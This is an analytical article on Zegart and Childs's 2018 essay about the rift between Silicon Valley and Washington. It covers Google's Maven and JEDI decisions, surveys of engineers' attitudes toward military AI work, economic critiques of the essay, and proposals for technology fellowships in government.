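# Amy Zegart on the Silicon Valley–Washington Divide as a National Security Problem

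## The 2018 essay and the events behind it

In December 2018 The Atlantic published *The Divide Between Silicon Valley and Washington Is a National-Security Threat*, an essay by Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, and Kevin Childs, an officer in the US Air Force. Nextgov, a news site that covers government technology, also published it. Zegart and Childs claimed that the people who make America's technology and those who make its security policy had grown so far apart that they could no longer understand or trust each other, and that this divide weakened the country against China and Russia. They used "Silicon Valley" to mean the large American technology companies and their engineers, and "Washington" to mean Congress, the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) and the officials around them.

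The essay appeared at the end of 2018, the year Google decided to give up a military AI project after employees protested. Zegart and Childs treated that episode and Facebook's troubles in Congress as signs of a deeper cultural rift between Silicon Valley and Washington, and they proposed remedies. Critics dispute that culture explains much of the conflict.

### The authors, and an earlier version of the argument

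Zegart studies how intelligence agencies work and why they fail. Her book *Spying Blind* (2007) examines the failures of the CIA and the FBI before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Hoover Institution, the policy research centre at Stanford where she is a senior fellow, calls it the leading academic study of those failures. She has worked for both parties, serving on Bill Clinton's National Security Council staff and advising George W. Bush's 2000 campaign on foreign policy, according to the introduction to *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview with her by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. She co-directed Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation from 2013 to 2018 and founded the university's cyber policy programme, according to the Clements Center's profile *Amy Zegart*. She also sits on the board of Kratos Defense & Security Solutions, a military contractor,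 which is relevant to her writing on how companies should treat the Pentagon.

Childs was a lieutenant colonel specialising in cyber operations. He spent the academic year 2018–19 at Hoover as a national security affairs fellow, according to the author's note in the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Digest* (2019), which reprinted the essay. Zegart runs that fellowship. The Stanford Daily, in *Hoover's NSAF Mentorship Program promotes learning between undergraduates, military professionals* (2019), listed Childs among the year's eight fellows. It reported that a branch of government nominates each fellow and that the fellows mentor small groups of undergraduates who have no military or government experience. Zegart and Childs therefore wrote from one of the few places where officers and future engineers met, and much of their evidence came from their own campus.

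Zegart had already tried out the idea in a short post for the security and law site Lawfare, *Policymakers are from Mars, Tech Company Engineers are from Venus*. In it she described a talk that she and Herb Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber policy, were about to give on "the suit-hoodie divide". She thought relations were getting worse, partly because of conflicting interests and serious disagreements over policy. But she attributed a large part of the trouble, "perhaps the hardest and most hidden part", to culture, saying that engineers and policymakers held different views of the role of government, how change comes about and what makes a career meaningful.

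In the post, Zegart cautioned that culture is "squishy", hard to see and hard to measure, and that it can vary a lot within a single organisation, as it does between the CIA's analysts and its clandestine service. In the December 2018 essay, she dropped most of that caution and most of the discussion of conflicting interests, apart from a few remarks about profits and markets, and she added numbers to the cultural explanation.

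### Google and the Pentagon in 2018

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 because military drones recorded far more footage than analysts could watch. The programme used machine learning, software that learns to recognise patterns from labelled examples, to pick out objects such as vehicles and people and flag them for a human analyst. Google supplied programming tools from TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, and helped the Pentagon apply them to object recognition. The company called the use non-offensive because the software only flagged images for people to review. Many of its employees doubted this distinction and argued that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with strikes.

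The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018. Within about a month, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, saying that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 4,000 employees eventually signed, and in May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen were resigning over the contract. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not seek to renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

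Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles. As first issued, they set out seven aims for the company's work, such as social benefit and the avoidance of unfair bias, and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
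- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other fields, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google's ban on weapons was therefore narrower than the ban on warfare technology its employees had asked for.

In October Google dropped out of the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. It also said that it would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had been willing to split the contract among several suppliers.

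Dragonfly was Google's code name for a search app that would filter out results the Chinese government censors. Google had pulled its search engine out of mainland China in 2010, and in August 2018 The Intercept revealed that the company was preparing to return. Human rights groups, American politicians and Google employees objected. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness about the ethics of what they were building. In December Pichai told a House committee that Google had no plans to launch a search service in China.

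Zegart and Childs compress these events into a couple of sentences, which distorts them. They write that Google executives, "citing ethical concerns", had "canceled" an AI project with the Pentagon and refused to bid for JEDI. Employees had demanded cancellation, but Google let the contract run to its end. The difference matters to a military customer because a supplier that abandons a contract halfway is a much worse risk than one that declines the next. Ethics was also only one of the two reasons Google gave for leaving the JEDI competition. Zegart and Childs describe Dragonfly as Google helping the Chinese government to develop a better censored search engine, but it was Google's own product, designed to satisfy Chinese rules, and Google had not launched it.

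Zegart and Childs also leave the Maven letter out of the essay. In their account of the year, executives have scruples about the Pentagon, and employees appear only as opponents of Dragonfly. But Google employees had objected to both projects. The charge that Google was "stiff-arming Washington" while it embraced Beijing is a fair complaint about the company's management. It describes the engineers poorly, though, and Zegart and Childs spend most of the rest of the essay trying to explain how engineers think.

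### The case for a divide

Zegart and Childs begin by arguing that China and Russia are challenging American interests through territorial aggression, unfair trade, cyber theft and information warfare, and through new weapons such as Russia's "Satan 2" nuclear missile and China's autonomous systems. Since Donald Trump took office, large majorities of both parties in Congress had responded by passing sanctions on Russia, tighter screening of Chinese investment in sensitive technology, and record increases in the defence budget. Zegart and Childs see agreement between the liberal senator Ron Wyden and the conservative senator John Cornyn as a sign of how serious the situation had become.

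They then claim that harnessing technology is "the key to victory" in this rivalry. They offer little argument for this, though the essay depends on it. The rift is more than a recruitment problem only if technology decides the rivalry, because then the state cannot do without what the companies have, and their lack of interest in the contest becomes dangerous.

Zegart and Childs rely on Keith Hennessey, who had headed the White House's National Economic Council under George W. Bush, for evidence of the lack of interest. Hennessey proposed a fill-in-the-blank test: China is a what of the United States? He thought policymakers of either party would probably answer "competitor", "strategic rival" or even "adversary", while Silicon Valley leaders would probably say "supplier", "investor" and especially "potential market". The test is a neat way to put the difference, but Hennessey was guessing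 at the answers, and Zegart and Childs report no occasion when anyone asked either group the question. All the answers he expected from Silicon Valley are commercial, which suggests a difference of interests at least as much as one of culture.

The authors named several prominent people who were already trying to bring the two communities together: former defence secretary Ash Carter, Eric Schmidt of Google, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Jen Pahlka of Code for America. The authors judged these efforts "nowhere near enough" because they saw the rift as three converging divides.

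#### The civil-military gap

Zegart and Childs describe a lack of contact between people who serve in the armed forces and people who do not. At the end of the Second World War, they write, veterans lived in seven of ten homes on a typical street. By 2018 the figure was two, and less than half a percent of the population was on active duty. A senior executive at a major Silicon Valley firm had told them that none of the company's engineers had ever seen anyone from the military. They reason that this separation leads to different views. Many people in technology companies have ethical qualms about helping soldiers to kill, while many in the defence community have ethical qualms about what they see as a loss of patriotism in the industry. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke for the defence community when asked what he would tell engineers at Google and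 Amazon: "Hey, we're the good guys."

The veteran figures cover the whole country and don't single out engineers. They show that Americans in general live among fewer veterans than their grandparents did, as one would expect after conscription ended in 1973 and the wartime generation died. To explain a protest at Google, the essay would need evidence that engineers know fewer soldiers than other Americans their age do, and its only evidence for that is the executive's remark. Taken literally, the remark is hard to believe. If two homes in ten still have a veteran in them, it is very unlikely that nobody on a large engineering staff has ever seen a member of the armed forces. The executive was presumably exaggerating to make a point.

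#### The training gap

According to the 2018 essay, Washington's leaders are mostly lawyers who struggle to understand new technology, and Silicon Valley's are mostly engineers who struggle to understand power politics. Congress had 222 lawyers and eight engineers. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, had 17 lawyers among its 25 members and one engineer, the only one in the Senate. "Mostly lawyers" is accurate for the committee but not for Congress as a whole, where lawyers held about 41 percent of the 535 seats. The scarcity of engineers, who made up 1.5 percent of Congress, is more striking than the number of lawyers.

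Zegart and Childs think policymakers' ignorance of technology matters more than it used to. Policymakers could easily grasp the essence of earlier technologies such as the telegraph, the automobile or nuclear fission, and the lag in policy was manageable. (Fission is an odd example, since few politicians of the 1940s could have explained it, though they had physicists to ask.) Digital technologies spread faster, and their effects on society are harder to foresee or contain. Engineers, in turn, know little about national security. The brightest young ones barely remember 9/11, think of the Cold War as ancient history, and can earn a computer science degree at an elite university without taking a course on cybersecurity. They learn to make a technology work but get little practice in imagining what a hostile user might do with it.

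The essay's main example is Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress on 10 and 11 April 2018. Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook could sustain a business whose users pay nothing, and Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether Twitter was the same thing as Facebook. Brian Schatz, regarded in Washington as one of the more technically minded senators, seemed to confuse social media, email and encrypted messaging. Carter later wrote that he wished members had been as badly prepared when they questioned him about war and peace.

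The industry saw the hearings this way. SiliconANGLE's *What's behind the growing divide between tech and government* (2018) described a San Francisco conference that September at which a speaker asked about 200 people whether they had watched the Senate hearings. Nearly everyone raised a hand. No one did when the speaker asked who thought the legislators understood how the technology industry worked. This is much better evidence of what the industry believed than of what senators knew. Hatch, for one, may have asked his question to get the answer on the record, as lawyers do in hearings.

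Zegart and Childs also fault Facebook, writing that policymakers were just as astonished to learn how far "naïveté and profits" had driven the company's decisions and how little Zuckerberg's team had considered that bad actors might use the platform. Zuckerberg conceded much of this in his opening statement, calling Facebook an idealistic company that for most of its existence had focused on the good that connecting people could do.

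#### The generational divide

Zegart and Childs write that power in Washington runs vertically and belongs to "gray eminences", while in Silicon Valley it runs horizontally and belongs to the young. They cite the ages of company founders. Steve Jobs started Apple at 21, Bill Gates left college in his junior year to start Microsoft, and Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook from his dormitory as a sophomore. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google at 25, were "old men" by comparison. Zegart and Childs say that thirty years of experience makes a person powerful in policy but obsolete in technology. They see the same difference among interns, who answer phones on Capitol Hill but launch rockets at SpaceX.

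This gap has the weakest support of the three. The age at which a few famous founders started their companies is poor evidence of who runs those companies decades later. When Google decided not to renew the Maven contract, Pichai was in his mid-forties and Greene in her sixties. The letter's signatories may well have been younger, and a workforce that can overrule managers of that age does fit the essay's account of horizontal power, but the essay does not make that argument. SpaceX, the essay's example of how Silicon Valley treats the young, is also a poor fit for the divide, because by 2018 it was a willing military supplier that launched satellites for American intelligence and the Air Force.

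### Who is at fault, and who is "Washington"

Zegart and Childs blame both sides, which they describe as "unable to trust or understand each other". They write that Congress does not understand the products it is supposed to oversee, that Facebook apologised in public while it fought regulation and its critics in private, and that the Pentagon insults the young engineers it wants to hire by telling them that industry is for people who care about money. The *Hoover Digest* reprinted the essay under a new title, "Tech in the Trenches", with a subtitle that criticised only Silicon Valley, for "a remarkable indifference to national defense". The reprint left out the paragraph on Google and Facebook, which contained the most direct evidence for this harsher charge.

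A larger difficulty is that the labels "Silicon Valley" and "Washington" cover institutions that deal with one another in different ways. Congress writes laws and questions executives, while the Pentagon buys products and recruits people. Facebook's dispute was with Congress, over privacy and election interference, and Google's was with its own staff, over what it should build for the Pentagon. Zegart and Childs treat all of this as one rift, which lets them use evidence about one pair of institutions as evidence about another. The number of lawyers in Congress helps explain a bad hearing on Facebook, but it has no obvious bearing on Maven. Carter, who ran the Pentagon until January 2017, held a doctorate in physics, and the Google employees objected to Maven because they understood quite well what the software could do.

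The authors address the Maven dispute more directly in a passing remark near the end, where they allow that Google engineers who object to improving the Pentagon's targeting might "jump at the chance" to defend American satellites. If so, the engineers were objecting to a particular use of their work, and more contact with soldiers would not necessarily have changed their minds.

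## Whether the divide was one of culture or of money

A divide between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon can mean that engineers object to military work or that technology companies do little of it. Zegart and Childs treated these as one claim, but either can be true without the other. A company can sell software to the Army while a third of its engineers wish it wouldn't, and a company full of willing engineers may never bid because it can't afford to wait two years for a contract. Surveys can measure engineers' objections, and contract records can show how much military work companies do, but neither shows why a company turns a contract down, which is what critics of the cultural explanation argued about most.

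### What engineers thought of military work

In the spring of 2020, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, emailed about 4,000 people who listed AI skills on LinkedIn and worked at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) reported the 160 replies in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* The title quotes one respondent's best reason for taking Pentagon work and another's best reason for refusing it. Nearly 40 percent felt neutral about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 38 percent felt positive, and fewer than a quarter felt negative. Views on the West Coast did not differ significantly from those on the East Coast, which is some evidence against the theory that the problem lies in Silicon Valley's culture.

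The answers depended heavily on the type of work. Aiken and colleagues showed each respondent one of five imaginary contracts that their employer might bid for. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on it. Of the 19 who read about augmented-reality headsets for American troops in combat, 42 percent (eight people) were. These groups are tiny, but the difference in willingness between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant. It also fits the essay's aside that an engineer who won't improve the Pentagon's targeting might gladly defend its satellites.

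Aiken and colleagues also asked what would make people more willing. Forty percent of those who already felt positive chose a growing threat from foreign adversaries, compared with 9 percent of those who felt negative. Zegart and Childs open with this appeal, which would probably have worked best on engineers who already felt positive.

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, published a larger survey in 2022, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. Between December 2020 and April 2021, it questioned 1,178 software engineers from Silicon Valley companies, traditional defence contractors and the alumni of leading computer science departments, according to Executive Gov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. RAND asked how comfortable they were with various military uses of AI, whereas CSET had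 asked its own respondents whether they would do the work themselves. Most of RAND's respondents were comfortable with a wide range of uses, but about a third of those at three large Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal ones. According to CSET's later comparison of the two studies, 71 percent of all RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without human supervision.

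More than three quarters of each group in the RAND survey regarded China and Russia as serious threats, and nearly 90 percent of all respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, Executive Gov reported. The survey comes close to Keith Hennessey's fill-in-the-blank test, and the engineers' answers look more like the ones he expected from Washington. But his test concerned the Valley's leaders, and a chief executive can regard China as both a threat and a market. RAND's respondents did show the distrust that the essay describes, but they had little trust in leaders of any kind, including their own, according to the key findings reproduced in UNDEF's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*.

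These percentages may not be reliable, because almost nobody replied to the surveys. The response rate was 4 percent for CSET's survey and 1.1 percent for RAND's, which implies that RAND sent more than 100,000 invitations. CSET's later comparison gives its own survey 164 responses and a rate of 1.4 percent, but the original report is the safer guide because it lists the rate for each round of emails. If engineers who dislike the military were more likely to ignore the invitation, both surveys make the industry look friendlier to the military than it is, and RAND's larger sample doesn't correct for that. The Pentagon also paid for the RAND study, as the Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies* records. Aiken and colleagues removed all mention of defence from some of their invitations and the response rate barely changed, which is mildly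 reassuring about who replied, though they called their results only a first step.

A newer survey of students supports the same conclusion. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates about their job searches. Of the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 48 percent had no concern about the military using their work, and 30 percent were concerned or strongly concerned. The whole sample ranked pay first and ethics last among six considerations in choosing a job. Respondents also underestimated their field's concern about military use, guessing that only 17 percent shared it. Two thirds of the 90 were in Canada, so the survey is only a rough guide to American opinion. It does suggest that moral objections only weakly predict what people will do when a large company offers them a job.

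### The civil-military gap, measured

RAND's survey also supplied evidence, missing from the essay, on contact between engineers and soldiers. Fewer than 2 percent of its Silicon Valley respondents had served in the armed forces, compared with almost 20 percent of those at defence contractors. Zegart and Childs were therefore right that people in the Valley have little direct experience of military life. It is less clear how unusual this makes them, because defence contractors recruit veterans. Other Americans of the same age and education would be a fairer comparison.

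The essay's claim that this separation produces a different view of the world is harder to support. RAND's groups differed tenfold in military service but gave broadly similar answers about foreign threats and the use of force. CSET did find that people who knew the Pentagon better, or had worked for an employer with Pentagon funding, were more positive about its projects. Contact may have changed their minds, but people who dislike the military also tend to avoid such employers, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

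Differences between the organisations themselves are easier to find. *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* (Voss and Ryseff, 2022) analysed the language of official documents from the Pentagon and software companies, and scored it on five types of culture that management researchers use: hierarchy, adhocracy (improvisation and experiment), market (competition and results), clan (loyalty and teamwork) and sense of duty. The Pentagon and the companies differed most on sense of duty, and also differed widely on hierarchy. They differed least on clan, and the gap on market was fairly small.

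The result on hierarchy supports what Zegart and Childs say about vertical and horizontal power, without relying on the ages of founders. But official documents record how an organisation wants its members to see it, which can differ greatly from how they behave. The finding also concerns the workplace, and an engineer may find the Pentagon exasperating to work in without objecting to its buying her company's software.

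### Why companies turned the work down

A month after the essay appeared, Olney (2019), in *The Rift Between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon Is Economic, Not Moral*, argued against explaining the rift by culture and generation. Rachel Olney was a doctoral student at Stanford and ran Geosite, a geographic data start-up. She doesn't mention Zegart and Childs, but her experience on the same campus gave her the opposite impression. She helped teach a Stanford class on technology and national security that filled all 200 places every year. She also cited a Reagan Institute survey in which millennials had about as much confidence in the military as older people did.

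Her own explanation is financial. Investors give a start-up at most 18 months to begin earning revenue, while the Pentagon might take two years from a first conversation to a signed contract, by which time the company may have failed. Geosite had about 20,000 possible customers in its first commercial market, so losing one sale hardly mattered, but the Pentagon offered only a couple of opportunities a year. Military customers also tend to want changes to a product, and each change can divert a small company from making what its other customers will buy. Olney had founded Geosite because naval special forces couldn't easily use geographic data, but she was spending most of her time selling to the energy industry.

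Olney applied the same reasoning to Google. She argued that Maven was a small contract and the revenue wasn't worth the public relations damage. She also did not believe that Google would have walked away from JEDI, a $10 billion contract, if it had thought it could beat Amazon, which had built the CIA's cloud. This is conjecture about Google's motives, but it is consistent with the company's other stated reason for withdrawing, that it was missing government certifications. Her third example is weaker. She wrote that Google's work in China continued because it would be very profitable, but a month earlier Sundar Pichai had told Congress that the company had no plans to launch a search service there.

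A later survey gives wider support to Olney's account of her own experience. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed business decision-makers at AI companies. Only 4.5 percent agreed even slightly that competing for and carrying out a Pentagon contract was simple. About 88 percent thought competing for one took more time and effort than competing for commercial work, and about 79 percent thought performing one cost more. Yet roughly 73 percent rated contributing to national security as very or extremely important when they chose customers. Because Bowne is a military lawyer, respondents may have overstated their patriotism to please him, but they had no such reason to complain about the contracting process.

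In *Economics Sure, but Don't Forget Ethics with Artificial Intelligence*, Kuzma and Wester argued that Olney's economic explanation was incomplete. Both were naval officers who had worked with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. They accepted that procurement was slow and described several efforts to speed it up, but they argued that Maven had become bad business only because Google's engineers refused to build products for war, so the economic decision rested on an ethical one. A technology company depends on a few people it can't easily replace. Computer science students at Stanford and elsewhere had written to Pichai that they would not interview with Google unless it dropped Maven, and at Clarifai, a smaller company on the project, the work had reportedly hurt morale and recruitment.

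Kuzma and Wester explain Maven better than Olney does. Olney herself says that an employee petition drove Google's decision, and faster procurement would not have stopped the petition. Her account better explains JEDI and the many small companies that never considered bidding. Employees' ethical objections also had influence only while engineers were scarce. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune (2026) that layoffs and cost-cutting had since weakened employees' influence.

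Frank Hoffman (2019), a retired Marine officer at the National Defense University, sharply criticized the objectors in *The Hypocrisy of the Techno-Moralists in the Coming Age of Autonomy*. He described them as a minority of engineers, about five percent of Google's workforce by his count, who claimed the moral high ground while leaving American troops in greater danger. He warned of a backlash if the industry helped the Chinese military for profit and refused to help the Pentagon. The charge of hypocrisy doesn't fit the engineers, because Google's employees had also protested against the company's Chinese search project. Hoffman's more serious argument is that refusing to help also harms people, because without AI the United States would fight longer and bloodier wars, at a disadvantage against enemies with fewer scruples. That is a fair challenge to anyone who signed the Maven letter, but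 it assumes that AI would make wars shorter and more precise, and he offers little evidence that it would.

Hoffman was probably right that the objectors were a minority, which helps to reconcile the surveys with what happened at Google. Companies do not put contract renewals to an employee vote, so enough angry employees can affect the decision even if most of their colleagues are neutral.

### How much business the companies did

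Many technology companies were already selling to the Pentagon, whatever their engineers thought. Jack Poulson, a former Google employee who ran the non-profit group Tech Inquiry, examined federal contract records from the beginning of 2016 to July 2020. He wrote *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Poulson, 2020) to answer the charge that the divide was a "national-security threat". That phrase also appears in the title of the Atlantic essay, but Poulson never mentions Zegart or Childs, and his notes name General Dunford and Michael Bloomberg. His study is therefore better read as a response to a view also expressed in the essay than as a reply to the essay itself.

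Poulson found that of the well-known technology companies he examined, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to be staying out of major military and law enforcement contracts. The Hewlett-Packard companies, IBM, Microsoft, Dell, AT&T and Verizon did the most defence work. Palantir and Anduril, which presented themselves as the Pentagon's friends, were modest suppliers by comparison. Much of the business was hard to see because it went through intermediaries. Amazon's military cloud contracts went almost entirely through resellers, and Google's Maven work had come through a contractor called ECS Federal. In May 2020, two years after the Maven protest, Google won another defence contract, this time from the Defense Innovation Unit for secure cloud management.

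The money involved is hard to measure from contract records. The record of the JEDI award to Microsoft in October 2019 lists a potential value of $10 billion, which is what the Pentagon would pay if it took up every option over ten years, and an obligated amount of zero. Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, explained that the winner was guaranteed only $1 million over the first two years, after which the Pentagon was free to stop. A total made up of contract ceilings would therefore count JEDI at ten thousand times its guaranteed value. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. A few other records list a ceiling of almost exactly one trillion dollars even though the government has committed nothing.

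Instead of adding up such numbers, Poulson ranked each company within each of 26 agencies by the money committed, by the value of the options already taken up and by the ceiling, and kept the highest rank. This method can handle messy records, but it favors companies whose contracts have high ceilings, even if little of the money has been committed. Microsoft ranked second among direct contractors at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, entirely because of JEDI's ceiling. "Silicon Valley" is also a loose description of Poulson's list. IBM, Microsoft, Dell, AT&T and Verizon are all based elsewhere, and Hewlett-Packard owed nearly all its high rankings to Perspecta, a spin-off based in Virginia. Poulson maintained that his conclusion held even without Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, since Cisco, Oracle, Nvidia and others were also substantial suppliers.

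Eric Lofgren, who writes about defence procurement, thought that Poulson had asked the wrong question. In Acquisition Talk's *Is there really a Silicon Valley/Military divide?* he agreed that Silicon Valley had not abandoned national security altogether, but pointed out that a company's rank doesn't show how much the work matters to it. He calculated that Microsoft's federal contracts in 2019 came to less than half of one percent of its revenue. JEDI would hardly have changed this, since even at its full ceiling it would have brought in $1 billion a year, compared with Microsoft's revenue that year of about $126 billion. Lofgren's figure for Amazon, $16 million in the 2020 fiscal year, is certainly too low, because a search under the company's name misses the resellers, and intelligence agencies don't publish their spending. His general point stands, and it supports Olney, because a customer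 that provides so little of a company's income can't expect the company to put up with much trouble.

Military procurement is also harder for small companies, most of which, unlike large ones, can't afford staff who understand it. Breaking Defense's *Silicon Valley Giants — Not Start-Ups — Dominate DoD Tech $$* made this point using Poulson's data, noting that the Pentagon had spent years courting start-ups while its money went to giants. The economic divide was therefore more between the Pentagon and small companies than between the Pentagon and the industry as a whole.

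Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, is the only critic here who names the essay. González (2024), in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, cites it as an example of a "common myth" and counters with $28 billion in military and intelligence contracts that went to three large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. That averages $5.6 billion a year, more than ten times the highest annual figure Lofgren found for Microsoft. Classified work and subcontracts may explain some of the difference, but its size suggests that contract ceilings make up a good part of the $28 billion.

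Even heavily discounted, González's figure refutes the idea that large technology companies were shunning the Pentagon. Zegart and Childs generalised about an industry from one year at Google. But "myth" is too strong a word for the rest of their diagnosis. Engineers in the Valley do have little contact with the armed forces, the Pentagon is much more hierarchical than the companies it wants to hire from, and a sizeable minority of engineers object to lethal uses of their work. The evidence goes against the essay's view of that objection as a symptom of indifference to China and Russia, and none of these studies tests its claim about the training of lawyers and engineers. More business with the Pentagon has not settled the argument inside the companies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among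 the firms with defence contracts. In February 2026, employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were urging their companies to refuse the Pentagon unrestricted use of their AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

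## The proposals for bringing engineers into government

The essay's remedies all concern people rather than contracts. If the problem is that engineers and officials hardly know each other, the solution is to bring them together. Zegart and Childs wanted to start with new graduates, who they thought were more open to new experiences.

### A new recruiting pitch

A few years before the essay appeared, Admiral Mike Rogers, who led both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), gave Stanford undergraduates the standard pitch that they should go into industry if they wanted money, or work for him if they wanted a mission bigger than themselves. It did not persuade them. Zegart and Childs later tried the message on a focus group of Stanford computer science majors, who shook their heads. Anna Mitchell, a senior, said that people often choose a company because they want to do social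 good, and would laugh if the government claimed to be the only place to do it. Michael Karr, a junior, pointed out that an engineer working on autonomous vehicles could be saving lives.

The students disliked the insult to industry, and the Pentagon could drop that without losing anything. The focus group doesn't support much more than that. Zegart and Childs don't give its size or explain how they chose its members, and they name only four students. Students who agree to discuss government service with a national security scholar and an Air Force officer are probably more interested in it than their classmates. The students may also have described their motives too favorably, since those in Abdalla and colleagues' survey ranked ethics last.

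Zegart and Childs would instead offer young engineers hard problems and large-scale impact early, without making them spend a career working up the ranks. Childs told potential recruits that working for him in the Air Force would earn them a medal for cyber operations that would get them arrested if they did them for anyone else. This is a better pitch than Rogers's because only the government can make it. But it appeals most to people who already want to attack enemy networks, and Zegart and Childs don't report trying it on the students.

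A bad pitch probably wasn't what kept engineers out of government. Travis Moore founded TechCongress, a non-profit that places technologists in congressional offices. In *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), Moore reported 865 applicants in a year, some willing to take six-figure pay cuts. Yet he estimated that fewer than twenty of Congress's nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a technical background, and he blamed the lack of any clear way in. The Pentagon also has plenty of applicants for junior posts, as Graham reported in *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000* (2026).

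Apprentices aren't the elite graduates Zegart and Childs had in mind. Those graduates have better offers, and for them the work itself may be the obstacle. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and was chaired by Eric Schmidt, concluded that pay was not the biggest problem. According to its *Technical Talent in Government*, the biggest was the perception, "and too often the reality", that technologists in government struggle to do meaningful work with modern tools. A new slogan would not improve the work or the tools.

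### Fifty fellows a year

The most detailed proposal is a Technology Fellows Program, a version of the White House Fellows program for younger people. It would select the 50 most talented American engineering students graduating from college and place them for a year with leaders such as the secretary of defense, the Air Force chief of staff or the commander of American forces in the Middle East. Special events would build each cohort into a lifelong network. After the year, the fellows would go to industry, often to jobs they had deferred.

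Zegart and Childs wanted "ambassadors, not lifers". An engineer who stays in government for a whole career has no colleagues in industry to influence. A former fellow at a technology company would have many, and they would at least know someone who had worked with the military. One student told Zegart and Childs, "Everyone has a friend at Google," and they imagined the effect if those friends included former fellows.

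Fellows would also choose projects that fitted both their values and their skills. Gleb Shevchuk, a sophomore, said the programme would need "a transparent discussion of ethics" and an understanding of people who dislike some of what the government does. To compete with technology companies, it would have to offer free housing and transport, and postings in cities such as Austin or Seattle rather than at Fort Meade, the Maryland base where the NSA has its headquarters. Postings in those cities clash with the rest of the plan, since anyone who works directly for the secretary of defense will mostly have to work at the Pentagon.

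Fifty fellows a year would make 500 alumni in ten years. About 4,000 Google employees signed the Maven letter. Frank Hoffman's count suggests they were five percent of the company's workforce, which would put the total at roughly 80,000. The alumni would spread out across the industry, but even if all 500 joined Google and stayed, they would make up about 0.6 percent of a workforce that size, and the letter's signers would outnumber them eight to one.

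If every alumnus had 100 colleagues and no two alumni shared any, the programme would reach 50,000 people in a decade. But the essay offers no evidence that working with a former fellow changes anyone's view of military work. CSET linked people's views of the Pentagon to their own knowledge of it, not to a colleague's.

A better argument for such a small programme is that fifty of the best engineering graduates each year would probably include some future founders and executives. A chief executive who decides whether to bid for a contract matters more than hundreds of employees without that authority. But most of the graduates would need a decade or two to reach such a position, so the programme would be slow to address a threat that Zegart and Childs present as urgent.

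About a year after the essay appeared, the defence authorisation act for 2020 allowed the Pentagon to create a similar scheme, the Technology and National Security Fellowship, with one-year posts in the department or in congressional offices that deal with defence. Moore credits the provision to Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen and says that TechCongress was its model. The 2019 act, which became law before the essay appeared, had already provided for a 12-month Pentagon fellowship for people with advanced degrees, described in Defense Civilian Personnel Advisory Services' *John S. McCain Strategic Defense Fellows Program*.

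The National Security Innovation Network's *New NSIN fellowship will connect top tech talent with key policy makers* (2020) promised technology fellows places in the offices of senior decision-makers, and the first cohort had only six fellows. For 2022, nine of 61 applicants received offers, according to the National Security Innovation Network (2022). TechCongress had drawn 14 times as many applicants, and so little competition was unlikely to make the fellowship prestigious. Some of the 2022 fellows were also not placed close to senior leaders. One was to review an Air Force laboratory's research on using deep learning to solve equations, and another was to organise courses and events for an Army laboratory in Texas. The fellowship's purpose was also nearly the reverse of the essay's, because the law aimed to increase the number of technically trained people the Pentagon employed.

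### The revolving door and the Sputnik precedent

In the longer term, Zegart and Childs wanted people to move more easily between industry and government. They praised the Defense Digital Service, a small Pentagon team of technologists, and Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, but called such programmes "green shoots surrounded by red tape". They took the principle from Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, who wanted "revolving door" to become a compliment. The term is usually an insult for officials who leave to work for the companies they dealt with. Roper wanted engineers to come into government to help, go back to industry and return later with fresh ideas. He said the government made this far too difficult.

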